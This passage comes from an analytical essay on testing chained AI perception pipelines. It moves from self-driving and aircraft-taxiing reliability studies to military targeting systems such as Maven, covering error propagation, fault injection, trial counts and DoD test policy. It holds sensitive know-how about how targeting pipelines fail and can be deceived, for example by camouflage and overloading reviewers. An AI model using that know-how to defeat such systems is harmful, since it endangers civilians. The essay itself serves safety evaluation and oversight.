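To find the chance that the car moves from one state to another, they add the probabilities of all the labels that would lead the controller to make that move. Software called a model checker then calculates the probability that the car meets the requirement.

A car that starts at speed 10 has to slow down at every step to stop in time for a pedestrian. In the first nine steps, the labels "pedestrian" and "object" both slow it down, so the chance of a suitable label is 12/15. At the last step only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of stopping is

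(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point for 0.0895. Raising the model's accuracy on pedestrians, 10/15, to the tenth power would give 0.017, about a fifth of the correct figure, because mistaking a pedestrian for an object usually does no harm here. A car that starts more slowly generally does better, since it gets more chances to recover from a wrong label.

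Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but less likely to drive past an object or an empty sidewalk when it should. Their formulas are simple to apply to a car that moves one cell at a time, because only the last label matters. With a recall of 90 percent and a precision of 70 percent, such a car stops for 90 percent of pedestrians and needlessly for 19 percent of objects. With a recall of 70 percent and a precision of 90 percent, it stops for 70 percent of pedestrians and 4 percent of objects. Maximizing either measure alone therefore makes the car fail one of the requirements more often.

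These formulas treat the three classes as equally common, which would be a serious mistake in a search for launchers. In the earlier example with 10,000 objects, the detector and classifier together had a precision of 65 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent. From that precision and the pair's recall, the formulas would give a false alarm rate of about 25 percent for each of the other two classes. An analyst should start from recall and false alarm rates and add the base rate separately.

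Badithela and colleagues prove that their Markov chain gives the probability implied by the matrix and the controller. They don't prove that the matrix describes a real camera on a street. Their matrix is illustrative, the scene never changes, and each label is drawn independently.

### Replacing a camera with a table

A later study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), used measured error rates. It analysed Boeing's experimental taxiing system, in which a neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is heading. The study replaced the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position or heading.

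They filled the table using 11,108 images. The network was right on 67.5 percent of the images in which the aircraft was heading straight (4,748 of 7,035), 96 percent of those in which it was heading left, and 52 percent of those in which it was heading right. They combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees. A calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, regardless of the network's size.

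They also added a check for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another image. About 82 percent of the images passed, and on those the accuracy for heading rose from 70 to 76 percent. The calculated probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far fell.

Rare mistakes are harder to include. The network never read a left heading as a right heading in 2,101 images, so the table gives this mistake a probability of zero. If the images were independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but left out transitions they had never observed. The software could handle only four steps within a two-hour limit.

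The result depends on the images being representative. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption, along with the assumption that conditions in use stay the same as in the data. They left validation with hardware simulations for future work, so nobody had yet compared their predicted probabilities with the behavior of a moving aircraft.

### Separate tables for bright and dark

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) sorted the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network estimated heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images and 54 percent of dark ones. The overall accuracy of 70 percent hid this difference.

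They built a separate table for each condition and calculated the risk of an error over two periods of 20 steps. An error again meant leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The figures are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90 percent chance of starting on the centre line and heading straight.

| Light in the two periods | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
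| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data throughout | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft in bright light and far too low for one in the dark. In the pooled model, the lighting is drawn at random for each image, so a single run can switch between day and night. The pooled figure is still a reasonable average. The accuracy figures imply that about 43 percent of the images were bright. If 43 percent of taxi runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, about 33 percent would end in an error. An official who saw only the pooled figure wouldn't know that nearly all of those errors happened in the dark.

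To join periods together, Watson and colleagues summarize each one by the chance of an error from every starting state and the chance of finishing in each other state. In a small example from the paper, a system in state 1 has a 20 percent chance of an error, a 60 percent chance of staying in state 1 and a 20 percent chance of moving to state 2. The chance of an error from state 2 is 10 percent. Over two periods, a system that starts in state 1 has an error probability of

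0.20 + 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.34.

They also prove a limit for cases where nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. Suppose each period has an error probability of at most ε for every start within certain limits, and a system that avoids an error always finishes within the same limits. Then the error probability over *k* periods, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they established this with ε = 0.306. The limit on the probability of error is 52 percent after two periods and 84 percent after five, which is too high to be reassuring. The method was more useful for finding conditions to avoid. In a simulated model race car, the worst-case error probability was 7 percent for four right turns and 34 percent for four left turns, so a designer might allow the car only on clockwise tracks. Watson and colleagues warn that such probabilities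 come from simplified models and that readers should take them "with a grain of salt".

An analyst could use the same approach for a targeting pipeline by multiplying the matrices separately for each kind of weather and then averaging the results. Suppose a detector and a classifier each have a false alarm rate of 1 percent in clear images and 19 percent in hazy ones, and half the images are hazy. Each model's rate averages 10 percent, and multiplying those averages gives a combined rate of 1 percent. Multiplying within each kind of weather gives 0.01 percent in clear images and 3.6 percent in hazy ones, an average of 1.8 percent. Among 9,900 objects that are not launchers, the expected number of wrong nominations rises from 99 to about 179. The difference is the variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty. Difficulty will still vary somewhat within each kind of weather,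 so even the higher figure may be too low.

### Errors that trigger more errors

Confusion matrices don't record when errors happen. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat errors in automated driving as events in time. Each stage makes some errors of its own at a constant rate. An error in the stage before it temporarily raises that rate:

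error rate at time *t* = λ + sum over earlier upstream errors of αβ × exp(−β(*t* − *t*ⱼ)).

Here λ is the stage's own error rate and *t*ⱼ is the time of an upstream error. The parameter α is the average number of extra errors that one upstream error triggers, and β controls how quickly the effect fades. (The paper also gives a version without the factor β in front of the exponential, in which α is the immediate jump in the error rate. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it belongs to.)

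In one test, Pan and colleagues set λ to 0.5 errors per unit of time and both α and β to 0.3, with two upstream modules that each made 0.2 errors per unit of time. An upstream error then immediately raises the downstream rate by 0.09, and half of that increase is gone after 2.3 units of time. In the long run, the downstream stage makes about 0.62 errors per unit of time, and about a fifth of them are caused by upstream errors.

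Error logs don't usually show which errors came from upstream. Pan and colleagues estimate this by giving each downstream error a probability of having started in its own stage, using those probabilities to update the parameters, and repeating. To save computing time, they divide the log into windows and ignore effects that cross from one window to the next. With 100 windows in a log of 5,000 time units, the method estimated α at about 0.28. With 500 windows, the estimate fell to 0.25 because more upstream errors were in different windows from their effects. They generated these logs from their own formula, so the test checks the estimation method but not whether real errors follow the formula.

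Pan and colleagues ran their second test in a driving simulator, because the existing data sets they reviewed covered single modules or whole vehicles but did not link errors from stage to stage. They injected errors into two object detectors and counted the resulting errors in the next stage, which locates objects on the road. They took the injection rates from published results for bad weather. In fog, for example, each detector had a 60 percent chance of an injected error. They fitted their model to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of location errors in the last 20 seconds.

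When the weather stayed the same throughout a run, their model predicted about as well as standard reliability models that ignore upstream errors. It did clearly better when bad weather came and went. This makes sense because a constant flow of upstream errors raises the downstream error rate by a constant amount, which a simpler model can include in its average error rate. None of the competing models used upstream errors, so the result is good evidence for recording them but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

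Several of the model's assumptions fit a targeting pipeline poorly. The model assumes that an upstream error can only raise the downstream error rate, and that errors can pass only from one stage to the next. It also assumes that the effect of an error fades, because a car keeps receiving new images that replace the old ones. An outdated database entry like Minab's stays wrong until someone corrects it.

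### Repeated looks and new camouflage

Treating repeated images as independent trials can make a prediction too high or too low. The fast car in Badithela and colleagues' study stops for a pedestrian 9 percent of the time if each image is labeled independently. It would stop 67 percent of the time if the first label persisted for the whole approach, because it would then need only one correct label.

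Assuming that errors are independent overstates a system's performance when it needs only one correct result from many attempts. If a detector finds a launcher in 70 percent of images, the chance of finding it at least once in five independent images is 99.8 percent. But if the detector misses 30 percent of launchers because nets hide them in every image, taking five images leaves recall at 70 percent. In the fatal Tempe crash, the software's labels for the woman were wrong in all nine entries of the log table. Even if each label had been as likely to be wrong as right, nine independent errors would occur only once in 512 cases. The crash shows that errors can persist, but a single case can't show how often they do.

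The extra check in the taxiing study has the same weakness. In the model, each image has a 17.9 percent chance of failing, and the aircraft aborts after ten failures in a row. If failures were independent, all ten images in a given series would fail about once in 30 million times. A dirty lens could make all ten fail together. Aborting is safe here, but an airline would need to know how often it would happen.

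Repeated images of the same vehicle also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images of launchers, 20 of each of 50 vehicles, and results for the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula for clustered samples, these are equivalent to about 95 independent images. The margin of error on a recall of 90 percent is then about 6 percentage points instead of 2.

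An opponent can also make hard inputs more common. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a model's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. They call the full set of input probabilities the operational profile. A launcher crew can change that profile by moving at dusk or parking among trucks. Bensalem and colleagues leave for further research the question of whether guarantees for single components can carry over to a whole system.

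Watson and colleagues' limit for conditions in any order would still hold if an opponent chose the order, as long as the analyst's data already included every condition. A new kind of net would need its own confusion matrix. Until someone has images of launchers under that net, the analyst can only try a range of assumed error rates and see how much the prediction changes.

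## How to test a composed pipeline

Predicting a pipeline's performance from component tests requires assumptions about how the stages work together, and only a test of the assembled pipeline can check those assumptions. A thorough tester would still test each stage separately first, then run several other kinds of test, because each kind can find faults that the others miss.

| Test | Example of a fault it can find |
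|---|---|
| Each model alone | The classifier confuses a rare type of launcher with a crane |
| Connections between stages | One program reads local time as universal time |
| One stage replaced with correct answers | A perfect detector would barely improve the final list |
| Known errors added on purpose | Three reviews in a row accept the same outdated record |
| Complete runs on scenes with known contents | Launchers end up too far down the list for anyone to review |
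| Field trials with operators and an opposing team | Reviewers in a hurry approve decoys |
| Repeats after every update | A better detector makes the classifier worse |

No military appears to have published results from all seven for a targeting pipeline.

### The models and the connections between them

Single models are the easiest to test. A computer can run a detector on thousands of images overnight, enough to reveal a weakness in fog or with one rare type of launcher. The classifier needs two test sets. One contains vehicles whose true class the tester knows, including some that the detector misses. The other, which gives the score that matters for the pipeline, contains whatever the detector passes on, including false alarms and objects for which the classifier has no category, such as the pipe truck.

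The prioritizer has no obvious answer key. Experienced targeting officers can rank the same candidates without seeing the software's order, but their disagreements will limit how precisely a tester can score the software. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. A tester can still check some simple properties. For example, lowering a vehicle's launcher score should not improve its rank, and shuffling the input list should not change the ranking.

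A script can test the connections between stages without images by sending thousands of artificial messages from one stage to the next and comparing what went in with what came out. If a detector writes a latitude as 34 degrees 30 minutes and the next program reads it as 34.30 degrees instead of 34.50, the target's recorded position shifts by about 22 kilometres. If a program reads Iranian local time as universal time, a sighting appears three and a half hours more recent than it is.

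Missing values need their own tests. When the classifier returns no score, the next program may substitute 0, which drops the vehicle from the list, or 1, which moves it to the top. The tester should also check that the reviewer's screen shows a database outage and the age of a depot record.

These tests can find only the mismatches that someone thought to look for. The upgraded depth model in Wu and colleagues' experiment would have passed them, although it made the car detector worse.

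### Correcting a stage and breaking it

A tester can measure how much one stage limits the whole pipeline by replacing that stage's output with the correct answers and running the remaining stages as usual, as Wu and colleagues and Nushi and colleagues did. In the example with 10,000 objects, the detector and classifier together nominated about 90 of the 100 launchers and 50 other objects. If either stage were perfect, the pipeline would nominate 95 launchers and nothing else. Each replacement removes all 50 wrong nominations, so adding the two improvements together would count 100 removed when there were only 50. The tester therefore has to replace stages in combination as well as one at a time.

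Replacing a stage's output with perfect data may also give the next stage inputs unlike those it was trained on. If the classifier learned from slightly misplaced boxes, perfectly placed boxes could make it less accurate, and the tester would underestimate the value of a better detector.

Replacing a stage shows the total effect of its errors, but not which errors the later stages can catch. A tester can measure that with fault injection, which means putting known errors into a copy of the pipeline and following them. Suppose the tester changes the labels of 200 trucks to "launcher" and logs where each false label is stopped. The database lookup rejects 60, the prioritizer ranks 50 too low for review, and the reviewer rejects 70. The remaining 20, or 10 percent, get through, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

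The injected errors have to resemble real ones. If the tester changes labels at random, most of the changed labels will be on ordinary trucks in good light, which a reviewer can easily recognize. Real errors are more common on vehicles that look like launchers, so it is better to draw the injected errors from a log of the classifier's past mistakes. The timing of the errors also matters. A test that switched a pedestrian's label several times a second would probably have exposed the fault in Uber's software before the crash in Tempe, whereas a test with one stable wrong label might not have.

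### Deciding which errors to inject

Nobody can inject every possible error, so safety engineers use several methods to find the ones that matter. The example of an outdated database record shows how these methods differ.

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with the accident and works backwards. The top of the tree might be "the pipeline nominates a school as a military site". For this to happen, the record must be outdated and every later check must miss it. Suppose 2 percent of records are outdated, and each of three checks misses one outdated record in five. If the checks are independent, the probability that a given site has an outdated record that gets past all of them is

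0.02 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00016,

or 1.6 sites in 10,000. But if all three checks consult the same record, they have nothing to compare it with. A careful analyst would then enter the outdated record as a single event that defeats every check, and the probability rises to 2 percent, or 200 sites in 10,000. The tree is useful mainly for finding such single events. Its probabilities are only as good as the analyst's knowledge of what the checks share.

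In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst works forwards, listing each component, the ways it can fail and what happens next. For the depot record, the failure is that nobody updated the entry when the site changed use. The lookup then returns "at known depot", and the prioritizer moves the vehicle up the list. Many engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. An outdated record that leads to a strike on a school might get 10 × 3 × 9, or 270. Duplicate entries that waste reviewers' time might get 4 × 10 × 7, or 280, and so rank higher. The list of failures is more useful than the ranking. The method can also miss accidents that need two failures, because the analyst considers one at a time.

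STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, starts from decisions instead of broken parts. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 missile programs, developed it with colleagues at MIT. The safety analyst asks how each action in a system could be unsafe if someone fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long. For example, a planner might approve a site as a target while civilians are using it. The safety analyst then asks why a competent planner might do that. The planner relies on the database for information about the site, and an intelligence analyst who notices a playground there may have no way to change the entry, as apparently happened with the school in Minab.

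No part has to fail in this account. The database stores what someone typed, and the planner follows the rules. STPA therefore leads to the requirement that a remark in any connected tool should mark the record as disputed until someone resolves it. The other two methods could easily miss this requirement. STPA does not give the probability that the fault will occur. To estimate that, the tester can change the recorded use of 50 sites in a copy of the database and count how many end up on the target list.

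### Complete runs and field trials

A complete run tests the whole pipeline on a scene whose contents the tester knows, such as a training range with launchers, pipe trucks and decoys in recorded positions. The tester compares the final list with what was there and counts lost launchers separately from wrong nominations. This is the most direct measure of end-to-end reliability. It can reveal combinations of errors that nobody thought to inject, and faults that appear only when the pipeline is busy. If each stage saves its inputs and outputs, the tester can also find where a launcher was lost.

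If one object in 1,000 is a launcher, a realistic test with 300 launchers needs 300,000 objects. A tester can instead measure recall on scenes with many launchers, measure the false alarm rate on other scenes, and calculate precision for the expected base rate. This works for software, but human reviewers may behave differently when half the vehicles they see are launchers, so their part of the test needs to include some long stretches with almost no launchers.

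CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, notes that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. A field trial therefore puts real operators under realistic time pressure. Some teams see the model's label immediately, while others see it only after recording their own judgment. Comparing the two groups shows how much the label influences the review.

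The trial also needs an opposing team that tries to deceive the pipeline and changes its methods after each round. Its success rate will be higher than the error rate on ordinary targets, because the team looks for weaknesses. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately for this reason. Standard test designs cover a selection of conditions and are based on the assumption that performance changes smoothly between them. A model might recognize a launcher when a net covers none or half of it, but fail when the net covers a third. According to the guidebook, standard designs tend to make such models look more predictable than they are.

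### How many trials are enough

Suppose a pipeline gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate *p* need not be zero, because a pipeline with a low rate can be lucky. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. Each failure during the test raises the number of trials needed.

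| Failures in the test | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

A good pipeline can easily fail such a test. A pipeline with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent meets the 1 percent requirement but has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.035 percent. If a few failures are acceptable, the test needs more trials. The tester should choose the number of trials and the number of permitted failures in advance. Otherwise a contractor could keep adding trials and stop as soon as the results looked good.

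Separate tests of the parts can in principle give the same assurance. If three stages each handle 300 launchers without a failure, the product rule puts the failure rate of the whole chain below 1 percent too, with the same 95 percent confidence. This holds only if each stage was tested on the inputs it would get in the pipeline.

The trials also have to be independent. Twenty photographs of the same launcher provide much less evidence than photographs of 20 different launchers. A result applies only to the conditions tested, so covering five kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain, with 300 launchers in each of the 20 combinations, would take 6,000 trials. If three vendors each update their model four times a year, repeating the whole test after every update would take 72,000 trials a year.

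Testing for wrong nominations takes more objects, but they are easier to find. In the earlier example, a search for 10 launchers among 10,000 objects required a combined false alarm rate of about one in 10,000 to reach 90 percent precision. To demonstrate that rate, the pipeline would have to process about 30,000 objects that are not launchers without nominating any of them. A few satellite images of a city might contain that many vehicles, but someone would have to confirm what they were.

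Current models are far from failure-free on launchers. For a pipeline with 90 percent recall, testing on 300 launchers gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough to check whether the pipeline is roughly as good as its maker claims but too large to detect a drop from 90 to 89 percent after an update. Running the old and new versions on the same scenes makes such a drop easier to detect, because the tester can focus on the objects where their outputs differ.

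### What official rules require

Operational tests check whether a system works for military units in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's manual for these tests, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers chained models. It says AI-enabled systems will probably include several models, and that test plans must consider "each model and the combined outcomes of such models". Testers must also evaluate how a model interacts with other components and with the people who use it.

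Several of the manual's other rules match steps in the test sequence. Testers must keep a set of test data that developers never see, and add to it over time. They must plan which tests to repeat when developers retrain a model, and detect when the data in use drift from the training data. They must also support returning to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

The manual sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials. It does not tell testers to replace a stage's output with correct answers, or to measure how many injected errors reach the end of the pipeline. A program could meet its wording with far too few complete runs to detect a 1 percent failure rate. The manual also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it does not cover a stage in which a language model ranks the targets, as Claude reportedly does in Maven.

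According to slides from the Pentagon information centre CSIAC (2025), instructions and manuals state what the Department of Defense requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it. A guidebook from February 2025 covers developmental tests, which engineers run while a system is still in development, and calls for results at the component, subsystem, full-system and mission levels. The Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025.

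Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires reviewers to approve a weapon that selects its own targets before formal development and again before it enters service. The reviewers check for plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive does not extend to software that only recommends targets, so a pipeline that proposes hundreds of targets a day for human approval does not need these reviews.

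A 2023 National Academies report on testing AI in the US Air Force recommended that the service put one senior leader in charge of the work. Since then, the pressure has been to reduce testing requirements. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, by the policy analysts Kane and Chaudhry (2026), describes a Pentagon board, created in January 2026, that can waive testing requirements unless they come from a statute. The manual is department policy, so the board may be able to waive parts of it. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI models and a committee to assign responsibility for oversight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had missed its deadlines for all three by August.

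Civilian standards for cars require broader evidence in some respects. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) compares three of them. ISO 26262 mostly covers faults in electronic systems, so a classifier that runs without faults but mistakes a van for a launcher would largely fall outside it. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as designed but meet unexpected conditions. UL 4600, written for highly automated vehicles, requires the developer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the whole system is safe, but it does not prescribe a particular technology or test.

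None of these standards applies to targeting, but a safety case would suit a pipeline well. The developer would have to state a claim, such as "an outdated record cannot lead to a strike unless someone has checked recent imagery", and produce evidence for it. A vendor's accuracy figure would not be enough. The approach's weakness is that it depends on someone independent to read the argument and look for gaps.

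### The test office and the evidence on Maven

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently reviews such evidence for the Pentagon. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant work that slowed rapid deployment, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

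Sources differ on the size of the civilian cut because they start from different totals. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites 126 authorized civilian positions before the order, while a table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists positions that add up to 89. The cut to 30 was therefore between 66 and 76 percent. By January 2026, the number of authorized positions had risen to 45.

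The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO they had been given more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A stopped support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. These are the views of people whose office had just lost most of its staff, but GAO also concluded that the office's capacity for oversight had fallen. GAO did not report that a faulty weapon had already reached troops.

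The office has the most trouble overseeing software that the Pentagon buys quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

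The public can now see less of DOT&E's work. The office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March, but by August the office had moved its reports behind a login that requires a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable for detailed faults, but it does not explain why the office could not publish a shorter version, or why reports that had been public for years, and that anyone may already have copied, had to be removed.

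In a 2024 comparison, Maven scored 60 percent at recognizing objects and human analysts scored 84 percent. Kane and Chaudhry describe these figures as the latest public test data for Maven and write that both come from the same evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps. That makes the comparison fairer than two separate tests would, but it doesn't cover the stages after object recognition.

That could change if the Pentagon manages Maven Smart System more formally. DefenseScoop reports that a 9 March memo set the end of the fiscal year as the deadline for making it a program of record, with its own place in the budget. That status would not guarantee independent testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the test office needs an explicit duty to oversee programs outside the largest category.

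### Safeguards while the pipeline runs

Even a large test cannot include every kind of net or every wrong record, so some checks have to run during use. The simplest is to pass the classifier's scores to later stages instead of a bare label, which takes little computing time. Engineers then have to recheck the scores' calibration whenever the base rate, the sensor or the model changes.

A stage can also abstain by marking an object as uncertain. Suppose the pipeline has nominated 90 of 100 launchers and 50 other objects, and the classifier withholds 30 of these nominations, 10 of which are launchers. The remaining list has 80 launchers and 30 other objects, so precision rises from about 64 to 73 percent. Recall falls from 90 to 80 percent unless someone examines the 30 withheld objects. An opponent could overload the reviewers by using smoke to make hundreds of vehicles hard to classify.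 Abstaining works only if people have time to examine the withheld cases and do not start approving them without looking when the queue is full.

Each record should include its source and age. Suppose 3 percent of sites change use each year and nobody updates their records. A one-year-old record then has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, and an eight-year-old record about 22 percent. A pipeline could block nominations based on old records until someone has compared them with recent images. Age should be counted from the last time anyone checked the site, not from the last edit to the record, because correcting the spelling of a place name may give information from 2018 a new date.

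Checks that use different evidence can catch errors that labels and dates do not reveal. Antonante and colleagues built one for Apollo, Baidu's open-source software for self-driving cars. Apollo lists the obstacles detected by camera, lidar and radar separately, then merges the results into a fourth list. The monitor runs three tests on each of the six pairs of lists, for a total of 18. It checks whether both lists contain the same number of obstacles, whether matching obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether they have the same label.

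One failed comparison shows that two lists conflict, but not which is wrong. If the camera's list conflicts with both the lidar's and the radar's, while those two match, a fault in the camera is the simplest explanation. One version of the monitor therefore searches for the smallest set of faults that could explain all the failed comparisons. Other versions use past faults to estimate how likely each one is. The monitors typically took less than five milliseconds to run. In simulated scenes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, they could give enough warning to stop the car.

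The result is encouraging for speed, but the 18 tests are not all independent, because half of them compare a sensor with the merged list, which already contains that sensor's data. If every sensor misses the same obstacle, all the comparisons pass. The method also needs several views of the same scene at nearly the same time, which a satellite may not provide.

For an outdated record, different evidence could be recent imagery or a call to someone who knows the area. Base rates also affect the warnings from such checks. If 20 of 1,000 records are outdated, and a monitor flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the others, it will produce 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. A false warning here takes up only the time someone spends looking at a photograph.

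### Cost and speed

The main objection to all this testing is that it delays deployment. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of release, and that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The objection has some force, because troops have to use a worse model for the six months that a better one might spend in testing. The vendor may also have replaced the tested version by the time the results arrive.

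Once a military has built its test scenes, software can repeat most of the sequence in hours or days, including the component tests, the interface tests, the replacements and many of the injections. Only the trials with people take much longer. A sensible rule might allow a minor update after the automated tests, but require new human trials if the content or order of the nominations changes by more than a set amount. Until those trials are finished, the new version could run alongside the old one without its output reaching commanders, and staff could investigate cases where the two versions' outputs differ.

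The expense is a stronger objection. No test range can field thousands of launchers in every kind of weather, and simulated images may leave out whatever their makers failed to anticipate. A military will have to accept weaker evidence for some conditions and tell its commanders which ones. Probasco and colleagues likewise recommend that users know where a system performs well and where it doesn't. A pipeline with good evidence only from deserts could still be useful there.

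Rosen and Anderson-Samways want an operator to review every AI-generated target carefully at each targeting stage. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a five-minute review at one stage would require about 83 people working continuously. Either the pace has to fall or careful reviews have to focus on old records, uncertain labels and places where civilians may be present. Testers could inject errors into the pipeline to check whether the affected cases are selected for careful review.

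Kane and Chaudhry argue that evaluation can speed up adoption, because commanders avoid software they don't trust. The article offers no measurements to support this claim, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Their comparison of delays is more convincing. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a military network can take 12 to 18 months. They would replace that process with provisional approval and continuous monitoring, and still require a separate test of whether the model works.
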